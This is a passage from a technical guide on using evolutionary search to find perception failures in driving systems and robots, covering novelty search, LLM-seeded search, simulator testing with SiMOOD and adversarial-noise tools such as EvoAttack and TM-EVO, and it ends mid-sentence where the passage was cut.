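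Crowding distance compares candidates by their objective values, so it can overlook variety in the perturbations. Smoke with lens water and blur with darkness might have the same danger and fidelity, and NSGA-II would treat them as crowded even though they are different failures. Deb and colleagues mention that the distance can use the candidates' settings instead. That would separate these two mixtures, but it could still keep many configurations that exploit the same weakness.

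### Archives and novelty search

An archive stores failures outside the population, so the search can move on without losing them. In the simplest version, a confirmed hazard enters the archive only if its configuration differs by at least a set amount from every hazard already stored. For vectors, the tester can add up the differences in level, so (3, 0, 2, 4) and (4, 0, 2, 3) are 2 apart. The fitness function can also penalise candidates that resemble archived ones, to steer the search elsewhere.

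The distance between configurations is an imperfect measure of how varied their failures are. Smoke and darkness can both hide a pedestrian by removing contrast, so they may cause the same failure. But moving a raindrop slightly can make the detector miss a different object.

Enki, a tool presented by Langford (2022), in *Assuring the Robustness and Resiliency of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, compares the model's behavior instead. It is a form of novelty search, which rewards a candidate for producing behavior unlike anything in the archive, whether or not that behavior is a failure. Enki encodes a raindrop on the lens as four values between 0 and 1, for its horizontal position, vertical position, radius and blur. It applies each candidate to a sample of images and records how well the network recognises each class, what share of its neurons are active, and which ones. If *p* is this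 record and *p*<sub>1</sub>, …, *p*<sub>*k*</sub> are the *k* most similar records in the archive,

novelty(*p*) = (‖*p* − *p*<sub>1</sub>‖ + … + ‖*p* − *p*<sub>*k*</sub>‖) / *k*.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the record contains only accuracy, *k* is 3, and the archive holds the values 0.90, 0.88 and 0.87. A candidate with an accuracy of 0.89 has a novelty of 0.013, while one with 0.50 has a novelty of 0.383 and is much more likely to enter the archive. Once the archive contains several candidates near 0.50, another one is no longer novel, so the search does not keep collecting the same result.

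In Langford's experiments, Enki ran for 50 generations with a population of 10, an archive of 50 and *k* = 3. It chose parents in tournaments of three, applied single-point crossover and mutated each value with a probability of 14%. After 30 generations, the raindrop search had concentrated on large drops near the centre of the image, which had the most varied effects. Each candidate applied to many images, so the result describes a general weakness rather than one specific to a single photograph.

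Langford compared Enki with random generation and DeepTest, a tool that selects image changes that increase neuron coverage. The tests used a classifier with 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a detector that found 88% of objects in KITTI, a set of street images. The table shows how many percentage points lower the accuracy or the share of objects found was on Enki's images.

| Effect | CIFAR-10, compared with random | CIFAR-10, compared with DeepTest | KITTI, compared with random | KITTI, compared with DeepTest |
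|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 52.8 | 50.3 | 6.3 | 9.7 |
| Contrast | 48.4 | 44.6 | 3.1 | 8.1 |
| Raindrop | 17.9 | 16.9 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| All three | 37.9 | 37.6 | 4.9 | 1.0 |

Enki produced harder images in every comparison, but its advantage was much smaller on street scenes and almost disappeared against DeepTest when all three effects were active. Some of the large gaps on CIFAR-10 may come from unreadable images. The brightness setting went down to 0, which produces a black image, and zero contrast produces a plain grey one. A search for unusual behavior will readily reach these extremes because almost any network behaves differently there.

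The archive may also account for some of the advantage. Enki generates about 500 candidates, ten in each of 50 generations, and keeps the 50 with the most varied effects. A stricter comparison would generate 500 random candidates and select the 50 most novel in the same way. Any remaining gap would come from the evolution.

DeepTest's results fit the earlier case against neuron coverage. For brightness and contrast, coverage and accuracy fell together, so a tool that searches for higher coverage moves away from failures. For raindrops, Langford found no strong relation between coverage and accuracy.

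A tester using novelty search for safety has to choose the behavior record carefully. If the record includes thousands of neurons and only a few measures of performance, the neurons can easily outweigh the performance measures in the distance formula. The archive may then fill with images that activate different neurons but have the same harmless outcome. For a braking test, it is better to record the object missed, the distance of the first detection and the impact speed. Enki can also serve as a first stage, and Langford suggests following it with an ordinary optimising search to find more tests like each case in the archive.

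### New seeds when the search stalls

When most of a population is closely related, crossover produces little variation. One remedy is to replace part of the population with new candidates. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) used the language model GPT-4 to generate these in *An LLM-Empowered Adaptive Evolutionary Algorithm For Multi-Component Deep Learning Systems*. Their method, µMOEA, searches for traffic scenarios in which the Baidu Apollo driving system violates a safety rule. Its candidates are movements of vehicles and pedestrians rather than image perturbations, but a perturbation search can also stall when its candidates become too similar.

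GPT-4 writes the initial population from a scenario description, the permitted values and some examples. A genetic algorithm then evolves this population with two objectives, bringing Apollo closer to a violation and making the scenarios different from one another. If the best candidates stay the same for a set number of generations, µMOEA sends GPT-4 the scenarios that did and did not cause violations, and requests new ones that differ from the successful ones. It measures the difference and repeats the request if the new scenarios are too similar.

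µMOEA also adjusts crossover and mutation as it runs. Good candidates are more likely to recombine, while poor ones are more likely to mutate. For a candidate with fitness *f*, the mutation value is

*m* = min{0.6 (*f*<sub>max</sub> − *f*) / (*f*<sub>mean</sub> − *f*<sub>min</sub>), 1}.

If the scores in the population have a minimum of 0, a mean of 0.4 and a maximum of 1, a candidate scoring 0.8 has a value of 0.3, one scoring 0.4 has a value of 0.9, and one scoring 0.2 reaches the limit of 1. The algorithm mutates candidates whose value reaches a threshold. It lowers this threshold when the scores become similar, so mutation increases as diversity falls.

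Tian and colleagues compared the full method with two reduced versions and with MOSAT, an earlier tool that uses NSGA-II. Each run lasted 24 hours, and the table gives averages. The researchers classified violations by tracing them to incorrect operations in Apollo's modules.

| Method | Scenarios tested | Violations | Types of violation | Scenarios per violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| µMOEA | 3,756 | 313 | 10 | 12 |
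| µMOEA, random first population | 3,922 | 308 | 10 | 12.7 |
| µMOEA, no new seeds | 3,352 | 138 | 6 | 24.3 |
| MOSAT | 3,541 | 57 | 6 | 62.1 |

The new seeds made the largest difference to variety. Without them, µMOEA found only six types of violation, the same number as MOSAT. The first population from GPT-4 mainly saved time at the start. The first violation appeared after 11 minutes, compared with 39 for a random population, but the totals after 24 hours were almost equal. Even without new seeds, µMOEA needed less than half as many scenarios per violation as MOSAT. The adaptive crossover and mutation may explain this, but that version also kept the first population from GPT-4.

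The experiment does not show whether the language model was necessary. None of the versions added random candidates when the search stalled, so the gain may come partly from adding new candidates of any kind. The test also covered only one driving system on one road.

For a vector of smoke, blur, darkness and lens water, random seeds are a sensible first remedy because they take almost no computation to generate and every vector is valid. When the best score has stalled for, say, five generations, the tester can replace the worst fifth of the population with random candidates and protect them from removal for a few generations. A language model is more likely to be worth using when candidates have a complicated structure that random sampling rarely gets right, such as a whole traffic scene with moving pedestrians and changing weather.

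## Running the search in a driving simulator

The most reliable way to score a configuration is to let the car drive with the perturbed images. SiMOOD (Ferreira et al., 2022) does this by connecting a genetic algorithm to CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. It searches for image effects, such as smoke or a wet lens, that lead to a hazard, whereas many related tools search for difficult traffic scenes or deliberate attacks on the model.

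### How SiMOOD works

SiMOOD has three parts: generation, simulation and evaluation. Generation uses the genetic algorithm to combine effects from 15 categories, with 175 settings in total. Simulation applies the combinations that the algorithm selected to every camera frame while the car drives. Evaluation records the hazards, the detector's accuracy, the processing time and the memory used.

Ferreira's project page, *Safe AI for autonomous vehicles*, instead gives a count of 30 transformations, each with several intensities. Both counts may be right if some categories contain more than one transformation. The page also lists novel classes among the kinds of OOD data, so SiMOOD can apparently change the scene as well as the image.

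The camera frames measure 1280 × 720 pixels, and perturbing them takes an extra 2.7 GB of memory, roughly the size of a thousand uncompressed frames. Ferreira and colleagues suggest parallel processing and data compression to reduce the load. They call it "offline" use when the tool searches for dangerous perturbations and "online" use when it replays a scene with perturbations the tester has picked. In most of the testing literature, offline testing instead means running the model on stored images, and online testing means a closed-loop test.

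The abstract and the presentation slides don't give the encoding or the fitness function, both of which a tester would need to rebuild the search. The encoding could be a vector with one position per category, or it could be an ordered list, since Ferreira and colleagues also varied the order of the effects. The slides include a chart of how many unique configurations the algorithm produced for each value of a parameter *ω*, based on 440 candidates across all the population sizes and numbers of generations. They don't define *ω*, so a tester would have to work out its meaning from the public code.

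The missing fitness function matters most, because the three parts could work together in two very different ways. The algorithm might rank mixtures by something it can calculate from images alone, with the simulator only checking the final selection. Or it might use the results of each simulated run in the ranking, so that the search responds to the hazards themselves, but then every candidate would need a simulation.

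### The hazards it found

Ferreira and colleagues report three hazards from single perturbations. In one, the car crashed into a fallen tree that the detector had missed. In another, it hit a pedestrian in heavy smoke. In the third, condensation on the lens caused a false detection.

The fallen tree is a different kind of failure from the other two. YOLO detectors usually learn from COCO, a dataset whose 80 object classes do not include trees. If Ferreira and colleagues used such a detector, it would probably have missed the tree on a perfectly clear image too. In that case, the crash is still a real hazard, but blur and smoke did not cause it, and the remedy is to train the detector to recognize trees or to add a sensor that detects any obstacle.

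The smoke case is closer to the kind of failure a perturbation search is meant to find, if a person could still have seen the pedestrian in the same frames. If a person could not, the failure was caused by the camera or the decision to drive at that speed, and a better detector would not help.

A search that scores only late braking would miss false detections. When the detector reports an object that isn't there, the car brakes early, so it stops farther from a real pedestrian and the configuration scores as safer than the clean image. To find these cases, the tester can add a scene with an empty road and score each configuration by how much the car slows down.

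The most useful result for planning a search is the mixture of two effects that hid a pedestrian when neither effect did so alone. A tester can confirm a case like this by running the scene clean, with each effect alone, and with both, using the same random seed for all four runs. If only the run with both effects ends in a crash, the mixture is the likely cause.

The evidence about order is weaker. Ferreira and colleagues describe a subtle difference in the image, though they present it under the heading "different outcomes". It isn't clear that changing the order ever turned a safe run into a crash, but the earlier example of the coat and the wall shows that it could in principle.

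With one detector and one fixed scene, none of these cases shows how common such hazards are.

### The claim of a tenfold speedup

In the abstract, Ferreira and colleagues state that SiMOOD cuts the time needed to find a set of hazards by a factor of at least ten in scenarios such as automatic emergency braking. The abstract and slides do not give the method SiMOOD was compared with, the evaluation budget, the number of hazards in the set or the number of repeated searches.

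The value of a tenfold saving depends on the method it replaces. The table shows this for three kinds of complete test, assuming one minute per simulated run and a fixed order of effects. Of the 175 settings, 15 mean "no effect", which leaves 160 active ones. The count of pairs assumes the active settings are spread evenly over the categories.

| Complete test | Runs | Time | Time after a tenfold saving |
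|---|---|---|---|
| Every effect alone, at every level | 160 | 2.7 hours | 16 minutes |
| Every pair of effects | about 12,000 | 8.3 days | 20 hours |
| Every mixture of up to 15 effects | about 10<sup>16</sup> | 19 billion years | 1.9 billion years |

The saving would cut the work for pairs from a week to a day, but it would make no practical difference for all mixtures. A tenfold improvement over random search would be remarkable, though, since the genetic algorithm in the pedestrian-crossing experiment by Ebadi and colleagues found only twice as many collisions as random testing.

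The possible gain over random search also depends on how rare crashes are. If one configuration in five causes a crash, random search finds one every five runs on average. Even a perfect search needs one run per crash, so it can be at most five times faster. In a scene where the pedestrian steps out late, almost any perturbation may cause a crash, so a genetic algorithm would find crashes little faster than random search.

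Luck can also make one search look much faster than another. Suppose one configuration in 100 causes a crash, and two identical random searches each continue until they find one. Each needs 100 simulator runs on average, but the number varies so much that the first search will be at least ten times faster than the second about 9% of the time. If each has to find five crashes, the chance drops below 0.1%. A single comparison would therefore be some evidence of a real difference if the set of hazards was large and did not consist of near copies of one crash.

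The claim is plausible for a scene with rare hazards, but a tester should not use the factor of ten to plan a budget.

### Stored images or a moving car

A tester can instead apply the perturbations to stored images and compare the model's outputs with the labels, which takes much less computing time than simulation. However, the outputs then have no effect on the next image, as they would in a closed-loop test.

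Many of the errors that such a test finds would not change how the car drives. The effect of a wrong class, for example, depends on how the rest of the system uses it. In their survey of safety monitors, Ferreira and colleagues describe a braking system that stops for a pedestrian but only slows slightly for a moving vehicle. If its detector labels a pedestrian as a vehicle, the car may hit the pedestrian.

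Other errors are small in every frame and become dangerous because they add up. For networks that steer, the usual measure on stored images is the mean absolute error,

MAE = (1/*n*) Σ |*θ*<sub>*j*</sub> − *θ̂*<sub>*j*</sub>|,

where *θ*<sub>*j*</sub> is the correct steering angle for image *j* and *θ̂*<sub>*j*</sub> the predicted one. Suppose a car with 2.7 m between its axles drives at 10 m/s along a straight lane, with 0.85 m to spare on each side. A constant steering error *δ*, in radians, moves it sideways by about *δs*² / (2 × 2.7) metres after *s* metres of road. The table compares a small constant error with a larger one that changes direction in every frame, at 20 frames per second.

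| Steering error | MAE | Sideways movement after 23 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5° to the left in every frame | 0.5° | 0.85 m, to the edge of the lane |
| 2° to the left and 2° to the right in turn | 2° | about 0.07 m |

The second error is four times larger than the first by the usual measure but almost harmless, while the first takes the car out of its lane in 2.3 seconds. Another common measure, which squares the errors before averaging, would make the second error look even larger relative to the first.

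The example assumes that the network never corrects the drift. A good network may well steer back, but stored images cannot show this either. They usually come from a human driver who stayed near the middle of the lane, so the network never has to recover from its own mistakes. *Mind the Gap!* (2021), a study of virtual and physical testing of self-driving systems, makes a related point. It calls testing on stored data ineffective for autonomous vehicles because nobody can foresee the chain of events that leads from small errors to a failure.

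*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) measured how often offline and online tests disagree. The study used three networks that turn camera images into steering angles and ran more than 700 scenarios in PreScan, a commercial driving simulator. It extends *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), the first empirical comparison of offline and online testing, which covered two of the three networks.

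Each scenario was a list of 32 values that described the road, the vehicles, the weather and the surroundings. Rules excluded impossible combinations. For example, a car could not exceed 20 km/h on a steep curved road. The available real recordings contained only sunny weather, whereas the simulator could also produce rain and snow. Ul Haq and colleagues therefore first checked whether simulated images could replace real ones for testing these networks, and concluded that they could.

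For these networks, large prediction errors on stored images always led to severe safety violations in the simulator. But many violations occurred without any large error on stored images, because small errors accumulated over time. A good result on stored images was therefore weak evidence that a network would drive safely.

The finding that large errors lead to unsafe driving may not hold for detectors. A steering network controls the car directly, so a large error immediately sends it the wrong way, but a detector's output first passes through the braking logic, which ignores most of the objects in the scene.

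### Effects that continue from one frame to the next

The quality of a closed-loop test is limited by the quality of the image sequence it feeds to the model. If a filter draws a new random pattern for every frame, droplets on the lens jump about. The slides on SiMOOD state that it perturbs every frame, but not whether it keeps the same random pattern from one frame to the next.

This can change the outcome of a run. Suppose the detector in the car that needs 10.33 m to stop could first see the pedestrian at 20 m. At 10 m/s and 20 frames per second, the camera takes 20 frames between 20 m and 10.5 m, the last point at which the car can still brake in time. Suppose also that a random pattern of droplets has an 80% chance of hiding the pedestrian.

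| Droplets | Brakes react to | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Same pattern throughout | One detection | 80% |
| New pattern in every frame | One detection | 1% |
| New pattern in every frame | Three detections in a row | 89% |

The pedestrian is either visible or hidden during the whole approach if the pattern is steady, but a new pattern in every frame gives the detector 20 separate chances, and the probability that it misses every time is 0.8<sup>20</sup>, or about 1%. However, many braking systems wait for several detections in a row to avoid braking for a single false one. If the system needs three, the changing pattern interrupts almost every series, and the car crashes more often than with steady droplets. A tester who draws new droplets for each frame could therefore report far too much danger or far too little.

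Safety monitors can also respond to flicker. The survey by Ferreira and colleagues describes one that flags an object as suspicious if it keeps appearing and disappearing in successive frames. Artificial flicker would set off this monitor and make it look effective, but steady water that hides the pedestrian from beginning to end would not trigger it.

The tester should therefore set the random seed once per run, not once per frame. For droplets and dirt, the tester draws one pattern at the start and keeps it or moves it slowly. Sensor noise changes from frame to frame, so it needs a new pattern each time. Fog needs a fixed strength with slowly changing density. In a search on stored images, the tester should apply the same rules and keep the frames in order, or the scores will not match the later simulation.

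### Time and repeatability

The time per run varies greatly between simulators and scenes. Ul Haq and colleagues needed around 350 hours for about 700 scenarios, or about half an hour each. The table shows how long a modest search of 1,000 runs, such as 20 candidates over 50 generations, would take at this and other speeds.

| Example | Time per run | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing, Ebadi and colleagues | about 10 seconds | 2.8 hours |
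| Traffic scenarios, Tian and colleagues | about 23 seconds | 6.4 hours |
| Assumption in the calculations here | 1 minute | 16.7 hours |
| Steering networks, Ul Haq and colleagues | about 30 minutes | 21 days |

The candidates within one generation don't depend on each other, so several computers can simulate them at the same time. Ten computers would reduce the 21 days to about two. The generations must run in order, because each one depends on the scores from the previous one.

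Shorter runs also help. A braking test can start 40 m before the pedestrian instead of at the beginning of the road, and end as soon as the car has stopped or hit someone. The run must start early enough for any tracking software to settle, because a tracker that starts with an empty memory may react late even without a perturbation.

In CARLA's synchronous mode, the simulator waits for the detector and the perturbation filters to finish before it moves the scene forward, so slow filters don't delay the car's reaction. The detector's own processing time doesn't delay it either, so the tester has to add a realistic delay to the braking command.

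Even then, two runs with identical settings can end differently, as Ebadi and colleagues found when many of their collisions did not recur. A search makes this worse because it selects extreme results. Suppose a search runs 1,000 configurations whose perturbations are all harmless, but each run has a 1% chance of a crash from random variation in traffic or timing. The search will report about ten crashes, none caused by the perturbations.

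The tester can remove most chance crashes by rerunning each crash five times with new seeds and keeping only those that crash again at least twice. A configuration with a 1% crash rate passes this check about once in 1,000 times, while one with a 50% crash rate passes 81% of the time. The original run should not count, because the search selected it for its bad outcome. The tester should also rerun the scene without the perturbation. If the car hits the pedestrian in one out of 20 of those runs, a crash rate of one in ten with light fog is weak evidence against the detector.

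### Screening on images and confirming in simulation

A search can try thousands of configurations on stored images and simulate only the most promising. This works particularly well for emergency braking. Until the car first brakes, the detector has not affected its movement, so the camera records the same scene whether or not the test is closed-loop. A recording of the approach can therefore show exactly when the detector first reports the pedestrian, provided the car's speed and the other road users' movements are fixed. The procedure has six steps.

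1. Run the scene in the simulator with every perturbation at level 0, and confirm that the car stops in time.
2. Repeat the approach with automatic braking switched off, and save every frame together with the pedestrian's true position. With braking left on, the car would stop far from the pedestrian, and the recording would lack the close frames that matter most.
3. Run the genetic algorithm on the saved frames. For each configuration, perturb the whole sequence, find the first detection that would trigger the brakes, and calculate the stopping margin.
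4. Simulate every configuration whose margin is below a cautious limit, such as 2 m. A limit of 0 would leave no room for errors in the braking formula.
5. Rerun each crash five times, as described above.
6. Simulate a random sample of the configurations that the screening rejected.

The last step matters because the screening can miss failures. The detector may report the pedestrian in one frame at 15 m, which leaves enough room to stop, and then lose them again at 13 m. The formula assumes the car keeps braking, but a real system may release the brakes. A false detection can also make the car brake early and then speed up again, so that it reaches the pedestrian at a moment the recording does not contain.

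Suppose the approach has 80 frames, and perturbing and checking each one takes 25 milliseconds. Each configuration then takes 2 seconds, whereas a simulation takes one minute.

| Step | Configurations or runs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Screen on saved frames | 10,000 | 5.6 hours |
| Simulate those with a margin below 2 m | 150 | 2.5 hours |
| Rerun the 90 that crash, five times each | 450 | 7.5 hours |
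| Simulate a sample of the rejected ones | 300 | 5 hours |

The whole test takes less than 21 hours, compared with almost seven days to simulate all 10,000 configurations once. But suppose 3 of the 300 rejected configurations in the sample crash. At that 1% rate, the screening probably missed about 100 crashes among the 9,850 configurations it rejected, more than the 90 it found. Because the sample is so small, the true number of missed crashes could be anywhere from about 20 to 285. Even if none of the 300 had crashed, the crash rate among the rejected configurations could still be as high as 1%.

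The tester should look at the missed crashes before running more simulations. If the detector lost the pedestrian again in all three, the tester can change the score to require that the detector keep reporting the pedestrian until the car would have stopped. The sample also represents only the configurations that the genetic algorithm tried, many of them similar, not the whole search space.

It helps to simulate a few candidates during the search as well as at the end. For example, every five generations the tester can simulate the ten best configurations and give them the simulator's scores. Otherwise the algorithm may spend the whole search on settings that exploit a weakness in the screening, such as one that delays detection on the recording but has no effect on the moving car.

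Screening is much less reliable for a network that steers, because its first wrong command changes the images it receives next. Ul Haq and colleagues looked for conditions under which tests on stored images would agree with the simulator, so that testers could skip some simulations. They found none with a probability of agreement above 71%, and concluded that testing on stored images cannot reduce the effort of closed-loop testing in practice.

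For such a network, it is better to run the genetic algorithm in the simulator from the start, with short runs and several computers. Stored images can still supply part of the first population. The configurations with the largest steering errors are good candidates, since such errors always led to violations in the experiments by Ul Haq and colleagues. The rest should be random, because many violations came from errors too small to stand out on stored images.

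## Evolving noise patterns and image regions

In the searches described so far, each candidate is a choice among named effects, such as smoke at level 2. An evolutionary search can also change the pixels directly, so that each candidate is a noise pattern or a set of altered regions. Researchers mostly use this approach to produce adversarial examples.

The search space is far larger than the roughly 10<sup>16</sup> mixtures of SiMOOD's effects. A colour image of 640 × 500 pixels contains 960,000 values. If the search could only raise each value by one step, lower it by one step or leave it alone, there would be 3<sup>960,000</sup> patterns, or about 10<sup>458,000</sup>. The changes are also much smaller than those made by fog or blur, and weather or camera faults may never produce them.

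Two common measures of a perturbation's size are L0, the number of changed pixels, and L2, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In a greyscale image, raising 100 pixels by 1 and raising a single pixel by 10 both give an L2 of 10, but L0 is 100 in the first case and 1 in the second.

### EvoAttack and TM-EVO

EvoAttack, a genetic algorithm from 2022, searches for noise that makes a detector miss every object in an image. Chan and Cheng (2025), in *Evoattack*, describe a later version that also covers the YOLOv5 detector and images from aerial vehicles. The algorithm needs only the detector's outputs. It minimizes a fitness function that adds up the confidence scores of all detected objects. It uses the detector's boxes from the previous generation to choose where to mutate, so it adds noise only to objects that the detector still finds.

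The mutation rate adapts because a fixed rate soon makes the noise visible. In a box of 160 × 200 pixels, a rate of 1% alters 320 pixels per generation, and after 100 generations about 63% of the box has changed at least once. EvoAttack starts with one pixel per object and adds another every *α* generations. After generation *β*, it switches to a faster rule,

*n* = *N* · *p* · *g* / *β*,

where *n* is the number of pixels to alter, *N* the number in the box, *p* the basic mutation rate and *g* the current generation. With *α* = 15, *β* = 750 and *p* = 0.01, the number rises slowly to 50 by generation 750, then jumps to 320 and keeps growing. Images that are easy to disrupt therefore receive little noise, while the search still makes progress on difficult ones.

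In the 2022 experiments, EvoAttack hid every object in 30 photographs from the COCO dataset, using 16 candidates and at most 2,000 generations. Against the RetinaNet detector, adaptive mutation changed 31% fewer pixels on average than a fixed mutation rate. On the 20 images that the search solved before generation *β*, adaptive mutation changed 82% fewer. EvoAttack had to change almost twice as many pixels to fool Faster R-CNN, another detector. It also needed less noise than random search, but some of that advantage may come from keeping the noise inside the boxes rather than from evolution, because the random search altered pixels all over the image.

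McIntyre-Garcia, Heymans and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Minimalist Adversarial Perturbations to Test Object-Detection Models*, extended EvoAttack to keep the noise small. Their tool, TM-EVO, minimises

*w*<sub>1</sub>*M*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*M*<sub>2</sub> + *w*<sub>3</sub>*M*<sub>3</sub>.

*M*<sub>1</sub> is the average confidence, *M*<sub>2</sub> is the fraction of pixels in the boxes that have been changed, and *M*<sub>3</sub> is a scaled version of L2. Their weights start at 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. At first, lowering the average confidence by 0.1 improves the score by only 0.01, while changing a tenth of the boxed pixels worsens it by 0.09, so the search stays close to the original image. Whenever the score has not improved for ten generations, TM-EVO raises *w*<sub>1</sub> by 5% and lowers the other two weights by 5%. After each mutation, it also restores some changed pixels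 to their original values, and keeps the resulting image if the confidence has not changed.

The researchers tested TM-EVO on five COCO images and five street images from KITTI, with five repeats on each of two detectors, Faster R-CNN and the transformer-based DETR. Both TM-EVO and EvoAttack succeeded every time. TM-EVO changed 60.8% fewer pixels than EvoAttack on average. Its L2 result was 30.9% better on Faster R-CNN, about equal on DETR with COCO images, and 10.2% worse on DETR with KITTI images. Neither tool was consistently faster.

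Ten images are a small sample, and the definition of success was generous. The search stopped once no object had a confidence above 0.9, whereas the EvoAttack experiments used a threshold of 0.7. A car that brakes for any detection above 0.5 might still respond to many of the objects counted as hidden. Both tools also try to hide every object in the picture, including those that don't matter for braking.

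### The Butterfly Effect study

EvoAttack places its noise on the objects, but noise elsewhere in the image can also affect their detection. In *Butterfly Effect Attack*, Doan, Yüksel and Cheng (2022) searched for small changes that disturb the detection of objects far from the changed pixels. They used NSGA-II with three objectives: keep the L2 norm of the noise small, reduce the overlap between the original and new boxes, and keep the noise far from the objects. The overlap is 1 if every box stays the same and 0 if the detector loses or reclassifies every object.

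The researchers trained 25 YOLOv5 and 25 DETR models from different random seeds and tested each on 16 KITTI images. Each search ran for 100 generations with 101 candidates. They allowed noise only in the right half of the image and looked for changes in the predictions on the left. In one image, faint noise on the right shrank DETR's box around a car on the left, while YOLOv5's predictions stayed the same even under clearly visible noise. In another, the noise led to a false detection of a person on the left.

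Overall, DETR lost more accuracy than YOLOv5, even with weaker noise. This is probably because a transformer's attention mechanism connects all parts of the image, so a change in one corner can affect the result in another. A search that mutates only inside the boxes would miss such failures.

The size of the distant effect is uncertain because the overlap score averages over all the boxes, including those in the noisy half, and the evidence for changes on the left is a set of example pictures with no count. The score also ignores newly created boxes, so the search found the non-existent person without being rewarded for it.

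### Guiding mutation with attribution maps

A pattern tuned to one photograph may stop working in the next video frame, so a test of a moving system needs patterns that work on many images. Doan and colleagues suggest averaging the objectives over several frames or detectors. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026) describes a genetic algorithm that evolves a single pattern to mislead several networks, with a penalty to keep the noise small.

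Testing every candidate on many images is slow, so it helps to choose carefully which parts of an image to change. PerturbationDrive uses Grad-CAM attribution maps to find the most influential pixels, and a search can mutate those pixels more often. *XMutant* (Chen, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to features such as the points that define a road's curve, instead of to individual pixels. Compared with a tool that mutates at random, XMutant found up to 125% more failures in digit recognition and up to 27% more in simulated driving. It was up to seven times faster on digits and twice as fast on driving.

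Unlike Grad-CAM, the method in *Out-of-the-box* (Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler, 2025) needs only the detector's outputs. It looks for a minimal set of pixels that is enough to produce a detection and aims the noise there, which leads to smaller and less visible changes. *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (2025) points out that the most vulnerable regions of the same image can differ between detectors, so each model needs its own map.

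### Noisy regions that drive a robot off its track

In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) combined attribution maps with patterns that work on many images. They tested a small wheeled robot that follows a track marked with coloured tape. A network turns each camera image into forward and turning speeds. Each candidate is up to ten noisy circles with radii of 3 to 10 pixels, which together cover less than 10% of the image.

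The researchers had 16,048 camera images, too many to test with every candidate. They described each image by its visual features and the robot's speeds, because two similar views can require different turns. They then clustered similar images and took one from each of the 51 clusters.

They made the attribution map with Integrated Gradients. This method brightens an image from black to normal in a series of steps, here 50, and adds up how strongly the output responds to each pixel along the way. The researchers summed the results over the 51 images,

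*H*<sub>*ij*</sub> = Σ |IG(*x*)<sub>*ij*</sub>|,

where *i* and *j* give the position of the pixel and *x* is the image. They then scaled the sums so that they formed a probability distribution. A pixel with a scaled value of 0.8 is four times as likely to be chosen as one with 0.2. The map biases four mutation operators, and the algorithm picks one of them at random each time.

| Operator | Effect on the candidate | How the map biases it |
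|---|---|---|
| Add | Places a new noisy circle | Towards influential areas |
| Remove | Deletes a circle | Towards deleting those in less influential areas |
| Move | Shifts a circle | Towards influential areas |
| Scale | Changes a circle's radius | Towards shrinking those in less influential areas |

The search aims to maximize the average change in turning speed over the 51 images and minimize the number of altered pixels. An archive holds up to 20 candidates from the Pareto front. In each of 1,000 steps, the algorithm picks a random candidate from the archive, mutates it and tests the result on all 51 images. It then uses dominance and crowding distance, as NSGA-II does, to choose which candidates to keep. It doesn't use crossover, so it is an evolutionary search but not a typical genetic algorithm.

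The robot doesn't move during the search. Afterwards, Sohail and colleagues ran every archived candidate twice in the Gazebo simulator and counted a success if the robot left the track. They compared the full method with three simpler ones, running 30 searches with each.

| Method | Images per candidate | Archive during the search | Attribution map | Median success rate | Median search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
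| Unguided search | 51 | No | No | 53.85% | 3,752 s |
| Single-image search | 1 | Yes | No | 50.0% | 2,920 s |
| Multi-image search | 51 | Yes | No | 57.5% | 4,556 s |
| Full method | 51 | Yes | Yes | 70.0% | 5,915 s |

The full method had a significantly higher success rate than each of the others. A randomly chosen search using the full method would beat a randomly chosen unguided search about 78% of the time. But the archive and the use of many images helped little without the map. Neither version without the map was significantly better than unguided search, and the difference between 50.0% and 57.5% was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

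The attribution map therefore seems to account for most of the gain, although a simpler map might have worked just as well. The network has to follow the tape, so a hand-drawn map that favours the tape's usual position would be a useful comparison. The full method also took 58% longer than unguided search. The success rate is the share of the final candidates that caused a failure, so it doesn't measure how many distinct failures each method finds per hour.

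### From the simulator to the real robot

Sohail and colleagues then tried 60 of the full method's perturbations on the physical robot, once each. Half had caused a failure in simulation and half had not. Because each perturbation had two simulator runs, they made 120 comparisons.

| | Robot left the track | Robot stayed on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator showed a failure | 58 | 3 |
| Simulator showed no failure | 28 | 31 |

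Precision is the share of simulated failures that also happened on the robot, here 58 of 61, or 0.95. Recall is the share of the robot's failures that the simulator had shown, here 58 of 86, or 0.67, so the simulator missed a third of them. When the simulated robot stayed on the track, the real one still left it in 28 of 59 comparisons, or 47%, so a safe result in simulation was weak evidence that the real robot would be safe.

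Recall also depends on how the researchers chose the 60 perturbations. In the median archive, 70% of the perturbations caused a failure in simulation, compared with half of the 60. With that mix and the same error rates, recall would be about 0.82, but a safe result in simulation would still be wrong 47% of the time.

The difference between simulator and robot is hard to interpret because the tracks differed. The simulated track was a large oval with long straights, while the real one was U-shaped with tighter turns. Some of the 28 missed failures may therefore come from the harder track rather than a flaw in the simulator. The failure times had a correlation of 0.62, so perturbations that caused failures quickly in simulation tended to do so on the robot too.

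Some of the robot's failures could also be due to chance, since each perturbation was run only once on the physical robot. The researchers reduced this risk by monitoring the battery and requiring two laps without perturbations after every recharge or reconnection. Despite these limits, the experiment is good evidence that noise found on stored images can make a real machine fail, at least for this robot and network.

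### Do such failures matter without an attacker?

*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) uses an aircraft approaching a runway as its example and argues that developers need to consider adversarial perturbations only where an adversary is present, because they are not natural events. A simple calculation seems to support this. If a failure required 1,000 pixel values to each change in the right direction, the probability of random noise getting them all right would be 2<sup>−1000</sup>, or about 10<sup>−301</sup>.

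However, a model rarely needs one exact pattern to fail. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that adversarial examples and errors in random noise have the same origin. For a linear model, which separates two classes with a flat boundary, the L2 distance from an image to the nearest error is

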